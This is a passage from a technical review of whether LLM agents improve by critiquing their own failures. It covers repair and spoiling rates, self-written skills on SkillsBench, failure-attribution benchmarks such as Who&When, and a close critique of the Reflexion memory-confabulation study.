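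A round of self-critique improves accuracy a only if the repair rate r and the spoiling rate h satisfy r/h > a/(1 − a). As Reitich points out, the repair rate must exceed three times the spoiling rate when accuracy is 75%, and 19 times when it is 95%. This helps explain the losses that Huang and colleagues found with GPT-4, which fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round. It had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have spoiled between eight and 17 right ones.

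The published counts from Zhang and from Stav and colleagues are detailed enough to calculate both rates. The last column gives the limit if the rates stayed the same over many rounds. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | First answer | r | h | Second answer | r/(r + h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% | 65% |
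| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 1% | 92.7% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% | 14% |

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose 26 points because it had few right answers to begin with. The larger one's score fell by one point. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its second answer was close to a fresh guess.

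Researchers have published several versions of this model. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) distinguished between the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones, and found that prompts that improved one tended to weaken the other. Zhang saw something similar on BoolQ, where the more forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of right answers spoiled more than the number of wrong answers fixed.

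Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the model to repeated rounds and derived the same limit. They estimated the rates from a single round, then predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. They judged the fit by comparing plots of predicted and actual accuracy, and report a close match. With Llama3-8B, they also set the starting accuracy at levels from 0 to 100%, and accuracy always moved towards the same final value. Their prompt repeated the question with only the latest answer, so the fit does not show that the rates stay constant when an agent writes critiques and remembers them.

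In at least one experiment with agents, the repair rate seems to fall over repeated attempts. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that agents had solved about 62% of image tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt fixed about 21% of the remaining failures, but the fourth and fifth fixed only about 8% each. By then the agents were mostly reusing earlier sequences of tools with small changes. They may have run out of new approaches, or only the hardest tasks may have been left.

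An agent with a reliable pass or fail signal stops when it passes, so it can't spoil a correct answer. This makes h zero and the limit 100% for any repair rate above zero, including that of plain retrying. The risk of spoiling returns when the agent applies a lesson from one task to others that it would have solved without help.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

SkillsBench offers strong evidence that agents can give themselves bad advice. Li and colleagues had three agents write skill documents for a task and then solve it using only those documents. They compared the results with those the same agents got without skills and with skills curated by people.

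| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. But the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no failure to misread. Li and colleagues traced the losses to three causes, and only one was confident but wrong advice. The other two were that the agent never found the documents it had written and that writing them took effort away from the task. The gain from curated skills may also be somewhat inflated, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference.

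Agents do better when they test what they write. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates skills while it works, runs tests on many of those that contain code, and revises them when a check fails. Over all 75 SkillsBench tasks in the comparison, it scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human ones, so its own skills delivered about half the benefit of human skills. On the tasks that its skills successfully covered, which are a favourable subset, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with human ones. Codex, also running GPT-5.5, gained from self-written skills in this comparison too, so some of the loss on SkillsBench may come from how the agents had to write and use their skills.

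*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a follow-up on financial tasks, found that self-written skills had almost no effect. They raised the average score of eight models by 0.5 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.1. Risk management was the exception, with a gain of 3.4 points. *FinSkillBench*, the first version of the study, reports that writing the skills doubled the median tokens per task, from about 20,000 to 40,000.

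Curated packages added 16.2 points in the same study, but much of this came from working code. Human-written documents alone added 5.6 points, and tools alone added 19.5. It is therefore fairer to compare the 0.5 points from agent-written documents with 5.6 than with 16.2. These agents also wrote their skills before answering, so the financial study, like SkillsBench, tests whether an agent can write useful advice in advance, not whether it can learn from a failure.

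### Where the two cases part

Defenders and sceptics of self-critique disagree on six points that experiments can test:

1. Whether a model can find the step that caused a failure. Defenders expect the observations in the trajectory to reveal it. Sceptics expect the critic to pass over a step that already looked right to the actor.
2. Whether another failure on the same task discredits a wrong critique, or the agent repeats the critique in different words.
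3. Whether useful lessons win out as an agent reuses and rewrites them. Sceptics expect error reproduction instead.
4. Whether rewards filter out bad critiques during training.
5. Whether more detailed feedback produces better critiques. Sceptics disagree among themselves here, because extra detail should help a critic that lacks evidence much more than one that misreads it.
6. Whether repeated feedback averages out the errors. Averaging can cancel random mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes every time, and the same problem affects agents' ratings of their own work.

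## Can a model tell which step caused the failure?

Researchers test whether a critic can find the faulty step under the name of failure attribution. They show a model a failed trajectory and ask for the earliest decisive error, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define by an experiment. Take one step, replace its action with a feasible correction, keep everything before it fixed, and run the attempt onward. If the attempt now succeeds, the step was a decisive error. The earliest such step is the root cause:

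t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t turns the failure into a success }

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. An ordinary program, by contrast, often halts with an error message at the point where it breaks.

Step accuracy is the share of logs in which the model names the exact step that was labelled. Agent accuracy, which applies when several agents work together, is the share in which the named step belongs to the right agent, even if it is the wrong step. Accuracy within a tolerance also counts a step as correct if it is within a few places of the labelled one.

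For a critique, step accuracy matters most. Agent accuracy is meaningless when a single agent took every step, and it can overstate a judge's ability even when there are several agents. In one test below, a small model named the right agent in 46% of long logs and the right step in none. Allowing some tolerance in the step is more reasonable, because a critique that is one step off may still describe the right mistake. But a model that picks a step just after the mistake may have found only its consequence, and an agent that fixes the consequence can make the same mistake again.

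### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs by systems in which several language-model agents cooperate. Of these logs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average about nine turns. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 52 turns. Human experts labelled one agent and one step in each log as responsible for the failure.

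The study prompted models in three ways. In "all at once", the judge reads the whole log. In "step by step", the judge sees the log gradually and decides at each point whether the mistake has happened. In "binary search", the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, and so on.

The results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with all-at-once prompting, models in the study identified the right agent 51% to 54% of the time but the right step only 12.5% to 13.5% of the time. Step-by-step prompting found the step more often. Jin and colleagues found that choosing a step at random is right about 16% of the time on the short logs and 6% on the long ones.

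Showing the judge the correct answer to the task helps somewhat. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the three prompts on Who&When with the open model Qwen3.5-9B. On short logs, the answer raised step accuracy from 17% to 21% with the all-at-once prompt and from 11% to 17% with the step-by-step prompt, but did not help binary search. On long logs, only the step-by-step prompt improved, from 16% to 18%. An agent that learns only that it failed has no correct answer to consult, so the figures without the answer are the relevant ones for self-critique.

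Some of the difficulty came from the logs in Who&When, which record what each agent wrote but not the full prompt and context it was reading. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 logs of failed runs that include those inputs, along with software for rerunning the systems. Two judging methods found the right step 16% and 17% of the time when given only the agents' outputs, and 28% and 30% of the time when given the full record. A judge that could also rerun the system from a suspect step reached 33%.

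All three of those higher figures assume that the judge knows the correct answer. Without it, they fall to between 23% and 28%.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Newer models are much better at identifying the step that caused a failure. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. The random baseline and the GPT-5.6 Luna result come from Jin and colleagues, the GPT-4o result from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, and the Claude Sonnet 4 result from *FALAT* (2026). The rest come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

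| Judge | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 21% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The best models now find the labelled step in about half of the short logs and a little over a third of the long ones. The ranking among them means little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 found the labelled step in 11 of the long logs, and GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 7.

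A better procedure can help as much as a better model. The search described in *FALAT*, which follows the dependencies between steps, reached 46% on short logs and 29% on long ones. Another approach is to train a model specifically to locate faults. *AgenTracer* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat much larger general models, most of which scored below 10%. Those scores are far below Claude Sonnet 4's in the table, so results for models of the same generation evidently depend a great deal on the test procedure.

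Expert labels can be wrong, so a benchmark with known causes is useful. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful attempt exactly, injects one error, and lets the attempt fail. This method produced 12,326 failed trajectories from 26 benchmarks. On a test set of 1,251 text logs, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna identified the injected step 64% of the time when it read step by step, but only 33% when it read the whole log at once. Random choice scored 26%. Reflexion's critic also reads a finished trajectory all at once, which may be the worse way to look for a fault.

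### When several steps could be to blame

Which step caused a failure may depend on the definition used. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 7. Under the definition at the start of this section, step 5 is the root cause, because correcting it would have saved the attempt. Chen and colleagues blame step 7, because the attempt was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. A judge that answers "step 5" would therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

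*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps are faulty. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by only one. The researchers then ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how many runs had flagged them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the steps that the most experts had marked were near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

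In and colleagues conclude that models seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is partly right, since such benchmarks mark some sensible answers wrong. But a ranking of steps can score well without putting the main cause first, and some steps that only one expert voted for may be that expert's mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna also missed more than a third of the errors in *Who&When Pro*, and ambiguity can't explain that result because the researchers know which errors they injected.

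If several causes are plausible, a critic should probably list them instead of committing to one. This fits Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that agents did better when they divided their remaining attempts among several strategies.

Re-running the attempt could settle some disagreements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should back their explanations of failures with re-runs, similar to the experiment that defines credit in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

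Restoring an agent's exact situation is hard because a saved state can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored these states, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases with a 5% tool-failure rate and in 20 with a 20% rate. The saved files were identical, but they left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every difference disappeared. The final grade never differed, so a researcher who looked only at pass or fail would not have noticed the problem.

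### Why late steps attract blame

An agent bases each step on the steps before it. After a mistake, it works from a false picture of the situation, and its later actions produce error messages, contradictions and repeated retries that can look much worse than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent makes an ordinary-looking click on the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then spends many conspicuous steps trying to recover.

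In Chen and colleagues' results for Magentic-One, the judge found the decisive error 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Most of this system's decisive errors come early, often in the initial plan, so the judge did worst where the errors were most common. But accuracy stayed fairly level across the log for the other two systems in the study, including SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

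To find the step that caused a failure, a critic needs more than a preference for earlier steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested several corrections to a method that scores each step for signs of error. Without correction, the method found the right step 39% of the time on short Who&When logs. The better of two penalties on late steps raised accuracy only to 41%, and choosing the earliest of the five most suspicious steps lowered it to 21%. Accuracy rose to 48% when the correction instead passed each suspicious step's score back to the earlier steps that the model had attended to most while reading it. On a larger set of 2,226 logs, however, the same correction added less than half a percentage point.

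Game-playing agents make this error about their own play. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write lessons after each game and read them before the next. One game was Othello on a six-by-six board. A player captures discs by trapping them between its own, and must pass if it has no legal move. In its 50th game, an agent called ReasoningBank had to pass twice near the end and lost 12–24. In its 51st, it had to pass at the same two points and lost 11–25.

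In its reflection on the second loss, the agent wrote that the game collapsed when it ran out of legal moves. That is accurate, but a forced pass can't be the decisive error, because the player has no other action. The cause has to be an earlier move that gave away corners or reduced the agent's later options. After the first loss, the agent did note that several moves had let the opponent take corners, so it identified some earlier causes. But according to Guo and colleagues, it did not reliably trace the collapse back to the choices that produced it.

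The researchers chose these two games to illustrate a type of failure, and they did not replay either one with a different earlier move. The games show what misplaced blame looks like in a self-critique, but not how common it is.

### What a model's internal states reveal

A model might represent the faulty step internally and still name the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues looked for such a representation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. For each step of a log, the probe takes the activations at the step's last token and scores how likely the step is to be the faulty one. The highest-scoring step is the prediction.

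Zheng and colleagues tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the best prompt for each model found the faulty step 11% to 24% of the time, and the probes found it 37% to 48% of the time. On long logs, prompts found it 4% to 18% of the time and probes 18% to 29%. They conclude that the models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show.

That conclusion may be too strong. The probes were trained on logs with the faulty step labelled, and the prompted models had no such training. A probe could have learned what faulty steps usually look like, or where they tend to occur, without the model itself having diagnosed the failure. Even the smallest model's probe scored 37% on short logs, well ahead of every prompted model in the group. That probe probably picked up some useful regularities, since a model of this size is less likely to have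 diagnosed the failures without reporting them when prompted.

A second experiment supports Zheng and colleagues better. They identified attention heads (components that determine which earlier text a model draws on) that tended to focus on the faulty step, and other heads that shaped the model's answer. While the model was answering, the researchers fed the step that the first group focused on into the second group. This "grafting" beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type, with accuracy of 22% to 38% on short logs and 11% to 29% on long ones. The models' attention therefore contained useful information that the models had not used in their answers, although the researchers still needed labelled logs to find the right heads.

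Jin and colleagues found that the faulty step does not stand out in a model's raw internal states. On a scale from 0 (no separation between faulty steps and the rest) to 1 (complete separation), the best untrained representation scored 0.17 on long logs and 0.03 on short ones. After they trained a small network to transform the internal states, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.29. A probe can still succeed on the raw states, because one informative direction among thousands is enough.

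Methods based on internal states do beat prompting when both use the same open model:

| Model | Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Best prompting method | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Internal states (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Step-by-step prompt | 32% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Internal states (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |

Methods that read the internal states of modest open models do not beat the best large models, which reached 52% and 39% by prompting alone. The studies used different and mostly small test sets, so the two approaches probably perform about equally well. Whether leading models would gain as much from these methods is unknown, because outside researchers can't read the internal states of closed models.

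Jin and colleagues' method reached 91% on *Who&When Pro* after training on other logs from that benchmark, but its accuracy fell to 45% and 33% on Who&When. This suggests that much of its accuracy depends on having seen similar logs, and perhaps on having learned what injected errors look like. An agent facing a new kind of task has no such training set. It also writes its critique in words, so the relevant measure is the accuracy of prompted answers, unless someone intervenes in the model.

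### Another system's error and one's own

Almost all of these figures come from judges reading logs that other systems produced, usually teams of agents. In self-critique, there is often only one agent, and the critic is the model that made the mistake.

The faulty step does not seem much easier to find when there is only one agent. When not given the correct answer, Chen and colleagues' log-reading judge found it in 27% of SWE-Agent's logs, compared with 25% and 26% for the two multi-agent systems. There were only 44 SWE-Agent logs, but the result is no evidence that confusion among many agents caused the low earlier results.

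An agent could find it easier or harder to judge its own work than another agent's. It can have access to its instructions, observations and sometimes its earlier reasoning, and the TraceElephant results show how much such context helps. But the blind spot described earlier may make the task harder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite figures for its size from *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which relabelling a model's wrong claim as an outside message raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. That experiment used single claims in maths and logic problems, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy an agent loses when judging a long log of its own actions.

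A critic may also blame the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes judges that decide whether a software task failed because of the agent or a defective test. The best judge, which could run code, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's failures, even though the failures were not their own. An agent that made the same error about its own attempt would conclude that it had nothing to change.

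In the earlier example, at least one critique in three had to be correct for reflection to match plain retrying. If a critique were correct exactly when it named the right step, the 2026 models in Zheng and colleagues' tests would meet that threshold on short logs, where their accuracy was 43% to 52%. On long logs, their accuracy ranged from 25% to 39%, so they would meet it only in some cases. Weaker models would mostly fall short.

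Step accuracy is only loosely related to success on the next attempt. In the mug and lamp example, the agent blamed the wrong decision but still succeeded because its reflection also recorded where the lamp was. A critic can also identify the right step but suggest a bad correction. Step accuracy therefore measures only whether the agent understood its failure, while the next attempt depends on how the agent uses that understanding.

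## Do wrong critiques persist when the same task is retried?

If an agent follows its own critique and fails again, the critique was probably wrong or incomplete, and the agent can write a different one. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) argue in *Honest Lying* that agents often write the same one again. They searched the logs that Shinn and colleagues had published with Reflexion for false beliefs that the agent stored after one failure and kept acting on, even though the environment restated the correct task at every reset. They call this "memory confabulation", after the psychological term for mistaking something invented for something observed.

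### Measuring repeated reflections

Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't name the object the task is about. This test is crude because it misses reflections that name the right object but blame the wrong step, as they acknowledge, and it wrongly flags sound advice such as "search the drawers before the shelves."

Their second measure is a repetition rate:

repetition rate = (reflections after the first that closely match an earlier one) / (number of reflections − 1)

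Dixit and colleagues call a task "frozen" when at least half of the agent's reflections after the first closely match an earlier one. Two reflections match closely if a text-comparison program rates their similarity at 0.85 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four closely match earlier ones, the task is frozen.

The ALFWorld logs cover 134 tasks, with up to 15 trials each, using GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks, and 16 of those were frozen. It needed 7.6 trials on average to solve the frozen tasks and 1.5 to solve the others. The correlation between the repetition rate and the number of trials was 0.81.

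Much of that correlation is built into the formula. A task that the agent solves after one failure has only one reflection, which can't repeat anything. Since the average for the other 34 tasks was 1.5, around half of them or more must have had only one reflection. Each further failure adds a reflection and gives later reflections more text to match, so a long run of failures will tend to have a high repetition rate even if the repetition does no harm. Reflexion's design also encourages copying, because in Shinn and colleagues' code the model reads up to three of its previous plans before it writes a new one.

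The repetition rate also depends more on wording than on meaning. On one HumanEval problem, a search for the zero of a polynomial, the agent blamed the failure in all nine reflections on the program not updating its lower and upper bounds, yet the repetition rate was only 0.5, presumably because the phrasing varied. An agent that repeats a true lesson because it can't carry it out also raises the rate as much as one that repeats a false lesson.

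### The mug that became a tomato

*Honest Lying* reports that none of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the correct object. In environment 22, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. According to Dixit and colleagues, it wrote about a tomato and a microwave after its first failure, and was still writing about them in its 14th reflection. The reflections also had both the object and the destination wrong in two other tasks, and only the object wrong in three more.

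If this is accurate, the agent lost track of what it had been asked to do while it still had the instruction, which is a worse error than blaming the wrong step. But the paper's numbers give some reason to doubt this account.

One of its tables lists how many trials the original run took to solve each of the 16 tasks, from 2 to 14, but then counts all 16 as unsolved within ten trials. Twelve of the 16 numbers are below ten, so both can't be right. The numbers add up to 121, the number of reflections, so they evidently count the failures before each success. The agent would have failed all 15 trials on a task it never solved, so only the mug task, with 14 reflections, could have remained unsolved. The solving times also fit the 130 of 134 tasks that Shinn and colleagues reported solving, although their public logs include additional runs and these may not be the published ones.

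The agent therefore seems to have solved at least 15 of these tasks while every reflection in its memory concerned the wrong object. This is possible because it could still read the task. Dixit and colleagues may instead have matched the reflections to the wrong tasks. They took the correct object from the names of the game files, whereas Reflexion's code stores reflections by each task's position in a list. If the order of the list had changed, they would have checked each reflection against a different task. Such a mix-up would explain why the count is exactly zero and why 14 reflections in a row concern a tomato, but it fits less well with the three tasks where the destination was right. Comparing the file names with the task sentences in the logs would settle the matter. Without that check, the zero is weak evidence that the agent forgot its task.

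### Pass or fail compared with unit tests

Dixit and colleagues attribute the repetition to thin feedback. An agent that learns only that it failed has to invent a cause, they argue, while a failed unit test tells it which input produced the wrong output. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs:

| Benchmark | Feedback | "Frozen" tasks | "Average repetition rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | 0.64 |
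| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.059 |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0.59 |

The HotpotQA row measures different things from the other rows. Its 46% is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, regardless of what its reflections contained. Its 0.059 is the rate at which the agent corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next. Dixit and colleagues read the other figures in the column as correction rates too, and write that the agent corrected 64% of its failures on ALFWorld and 83% on WebShop. By their own definition, those figures are repetition rates, so higher is worse. An agent that corrected 83% of its WebShop failures at each trial would have finished nearly every task within two or three trials, but Shinn and colleagues stopped that run after four because the agent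 was not improving. The claim that unit tests made the agent correct itself at nearly ten times the HotpotQA rate has the same flaw, because that ratio is a repetition rate divided by a correction rate.

Without HotpotQA, the comparison rests on three benchmarks. Chance could easily explain the difference between 4 of 23 tasks and 16 of 50. The WebShop figure is too high for chance to explain easily, and it is consistent with Shinn and colleagues' remark that the agent wrote no helpful reflections there. Of 218 reflections on frozen WebShop tasks, 121 described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet. But shopping differs from programming in much more than its feedback. The HumanEval feedback also came from tests the agent wrote itself, so some of it was wrong.

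### Wiping the memory

Repeated reflections could cause failure, or they could be a by-product of tasks that the agent can't do. To separate the two, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, allowing up to ten trials per task and wiping the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp. Those tasks had taken seven and eight trials in the original logs. The agent failed the other 14. Dixit and colleagues conclude that memory had harmed the agent on the two lamp tasks, and that the other 14 were beyond its ability.

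Neither conclusion is secure. The researchers compared the new runs with the old logs instead of rerunning GPT-3.5-turbo with its memory intact, so a different version of the model or luck could explain the change. If "one trial" means the first attempt, wiping the memory can't have helped, because the memory is empty at that point. The phrase may instead mean one failure followed by a success. Even then, GPT-4o-mini solved the same two tasks just as fast with ordinary Reflexion memory.

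The solving times suggest that the original agent solved ten of the 14 supposedly impossible tasks within ten trials. Taken at face value, memory helped the agent on ten tasks and hurt it on two, the opposite of what the paper argues, but the old and new runs are too poorly matched to support either conclusion.

Wiping the memory may also leave the agent with fewer distinct attempts than the number of trials suggests. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying from a clean context multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. A model that always picks its most likely action will pick the same one again if its context hasn't changed. If sampling in the memory-free runs was nearly deterministic, most of the ten trials may have largely repeated the first.

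The ALFWorld comparison by Bai and colleagues is a fairer test because all five versions of their agent started from the same 58 first-trial failures. The versions differed in how often the agent saw its reflections. The best version recovered 33 of the failures, while 49 were recovered by at least one version. Luck explains some of this difference, since five versions make many more attempts than one. Still, no single policy for showing reflections suited every task, as one would expect if some reflections help and others mislead.

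*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compares written critiques with a stronger baseline than a plain retry, in which the agent rereads the full transcript of its failed attempt. The larger of the two models tested failed 85 of 450 first attempts at real Python bugs. Retrying with a written critique fixed 7.1 percentage points more of these failures than a plain retry did, and retrying with the transcript fixed 10.6 points more. Both estimates have margins of about 19 points. The critique did 3.5 points worse than the transcript, with an interval from 14.1 points worse to 8.2 better. These results show no sign that a critique keeps the agent stuck, but the study is too small to rule it out.

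### Telling the agent what failed

Dixit and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing false reflections. In the first, the agent had to quote the exact step that had failed before explaining the cause and writing a new plan. With this change, it solved the same two tasks as it had when its memory was wiped. In the second, a program did part of the diagnosis. It searched the log for repeated actions and for actions that had produced the reply "Nothing happens", then added them to the prompt for the next reflection.

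With this program, the agent named the correct object in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task in its first line and included an instruction to name the exact objects from the agent's log. An agent could score well just by copying that first line, so the rise from 0% to 86% is weak evidence that its diagnoses improved. The total of 156 is also too high, because ten trials per task with three tasks solved early should have produced no more than 137 reflections.

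The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it solved without memory. In the additional task, it had to examine a mug under a lamp, but it kept following a search route that didn't suit the room. Once the prompt flagged the action that had produced "Nothing happens", the agent looked for and found a different lamp. This is encouraging, but one additional task in a single run could be luck.

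On HumanEval, a similar program gave the agent the failed test and the type of error. The average repetition rate on the four frozen problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them on the first try and so wrote no reflections. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, and the agent failed one that it had previously solved. The total number of problems solved stayed at two.

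The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model one generation newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, are more informative because Dixit and colleagues ran it with the ordinary Reflexion prompt. It named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections, but its repetition rate was still 0.53, and it solved only two of the 16 tasks, no more than GPT-3.5-turbo had solved without memory. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then issued lines of the plan as if they were actions for nine trials in a row.

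*Honest Lying* gives good evidence that Reflexion agents often repeat their reflections when they keep failing, especially on WebShop. It doesn't establish that the agents forgot their tasks or that the repetition caused them to fail.

### Repeated mistakes with and without a critique

An agent may repeat a mistake because its critique was wrong, or because the model tends to make that mistake regardless of the critique. An experiment in *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) can help distinguish these causes because it included retries without a critique. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people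 first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any of them found a fault. Of 256 questions, 59 passed. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure and used the explanation to write advice. The model then retried the task with three different forms of the advice in its prompt, and once without advice.

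Second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time (484 of 567). This excludes the second attempts that succeeded, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%. If each of the 197 failed questions went through all four kinds of retry, about 61% of all second attempts repeated the original kind of failure.

Much of this repetition would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure account for most of the bad questions. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated how much by randomly shuffling the failure types among second attempts that shared the same task version and form of advice. This gave an expected rate of 74.7%, so the models repeated themselves only 10.7 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The failure labels are also uncertain, since the judges agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect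 agreement and 0 is chance).

Critiques do not seem to have caused the excess. When retries without advice failed, they repeated the original kind of failure 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% for retries with advice. These differences favoured the critiques but could be due to chance. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having another try. Full explanations did somewhat better than the other forms of advice overall, though the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Based on the published averages for each model, those built for extended reasoning gained about 22 points, the same as the rest.

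One reported example shows how a mistake can persist despite a fluent critique. The model o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day and stated that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known questions. After the question failed, the model justified the same choice again and reproduced the riddle. Both times, it correctly repeated the rule against copying but was wrong about whether the rule applied.

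### Copying what is already in the prompt

Models also tend to repeat what is in their prompt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions in the prompts of seven open models. When the models answered incorrectly, more than 75% of their answers repeated one of those in the prompt. The researchers had picked the wrong answers at random, so the models were not simply making errors they already favoured.

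A model seems less likely to repeat its failed work when it also sees a written critique than when it sees the failed work alone. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, small code models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one 33% to 68% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Adding a reflection made the new program somewhat less similar to the failed one than adding test feedback did, but it was still much more similar than a fresh attempt.

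Keeping a record of a failure can help when the model would be likely to make the same error anyway. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that models repeated their own bad moves less often when the record stayed in the prompt than when the researchers deleted it, but they still repeated many. When the model strongly preferred a move, an abstract description of the failure discouraged it less than the exact record did. Self-critiques are usually abstract, which may partly explain why the repair agent did no better with its written lesson than with the transcript.

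### What separate critics changed

Several critics might help if a single model keeps returning to the same explanation. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025, *MAR*) first replicated Reflexion on HotpotQA and HumanEval. GPT-3.5 rose from 32% to 44% over five trials on 100 hard HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4 rose from 81.7% to 89.4% with one retry on HumanEval. In the logs of the remaining failures, however, they often found reflections that restated the original reasoning or defended it with new mistakes. In the programming tasks, the same faulty loops and off-by-one errors came back after each reflection. The paper does not report how often these patterns occurred. *CoMem* (2026) also notes that reflections by the model that failed "tend to restate one explanation".

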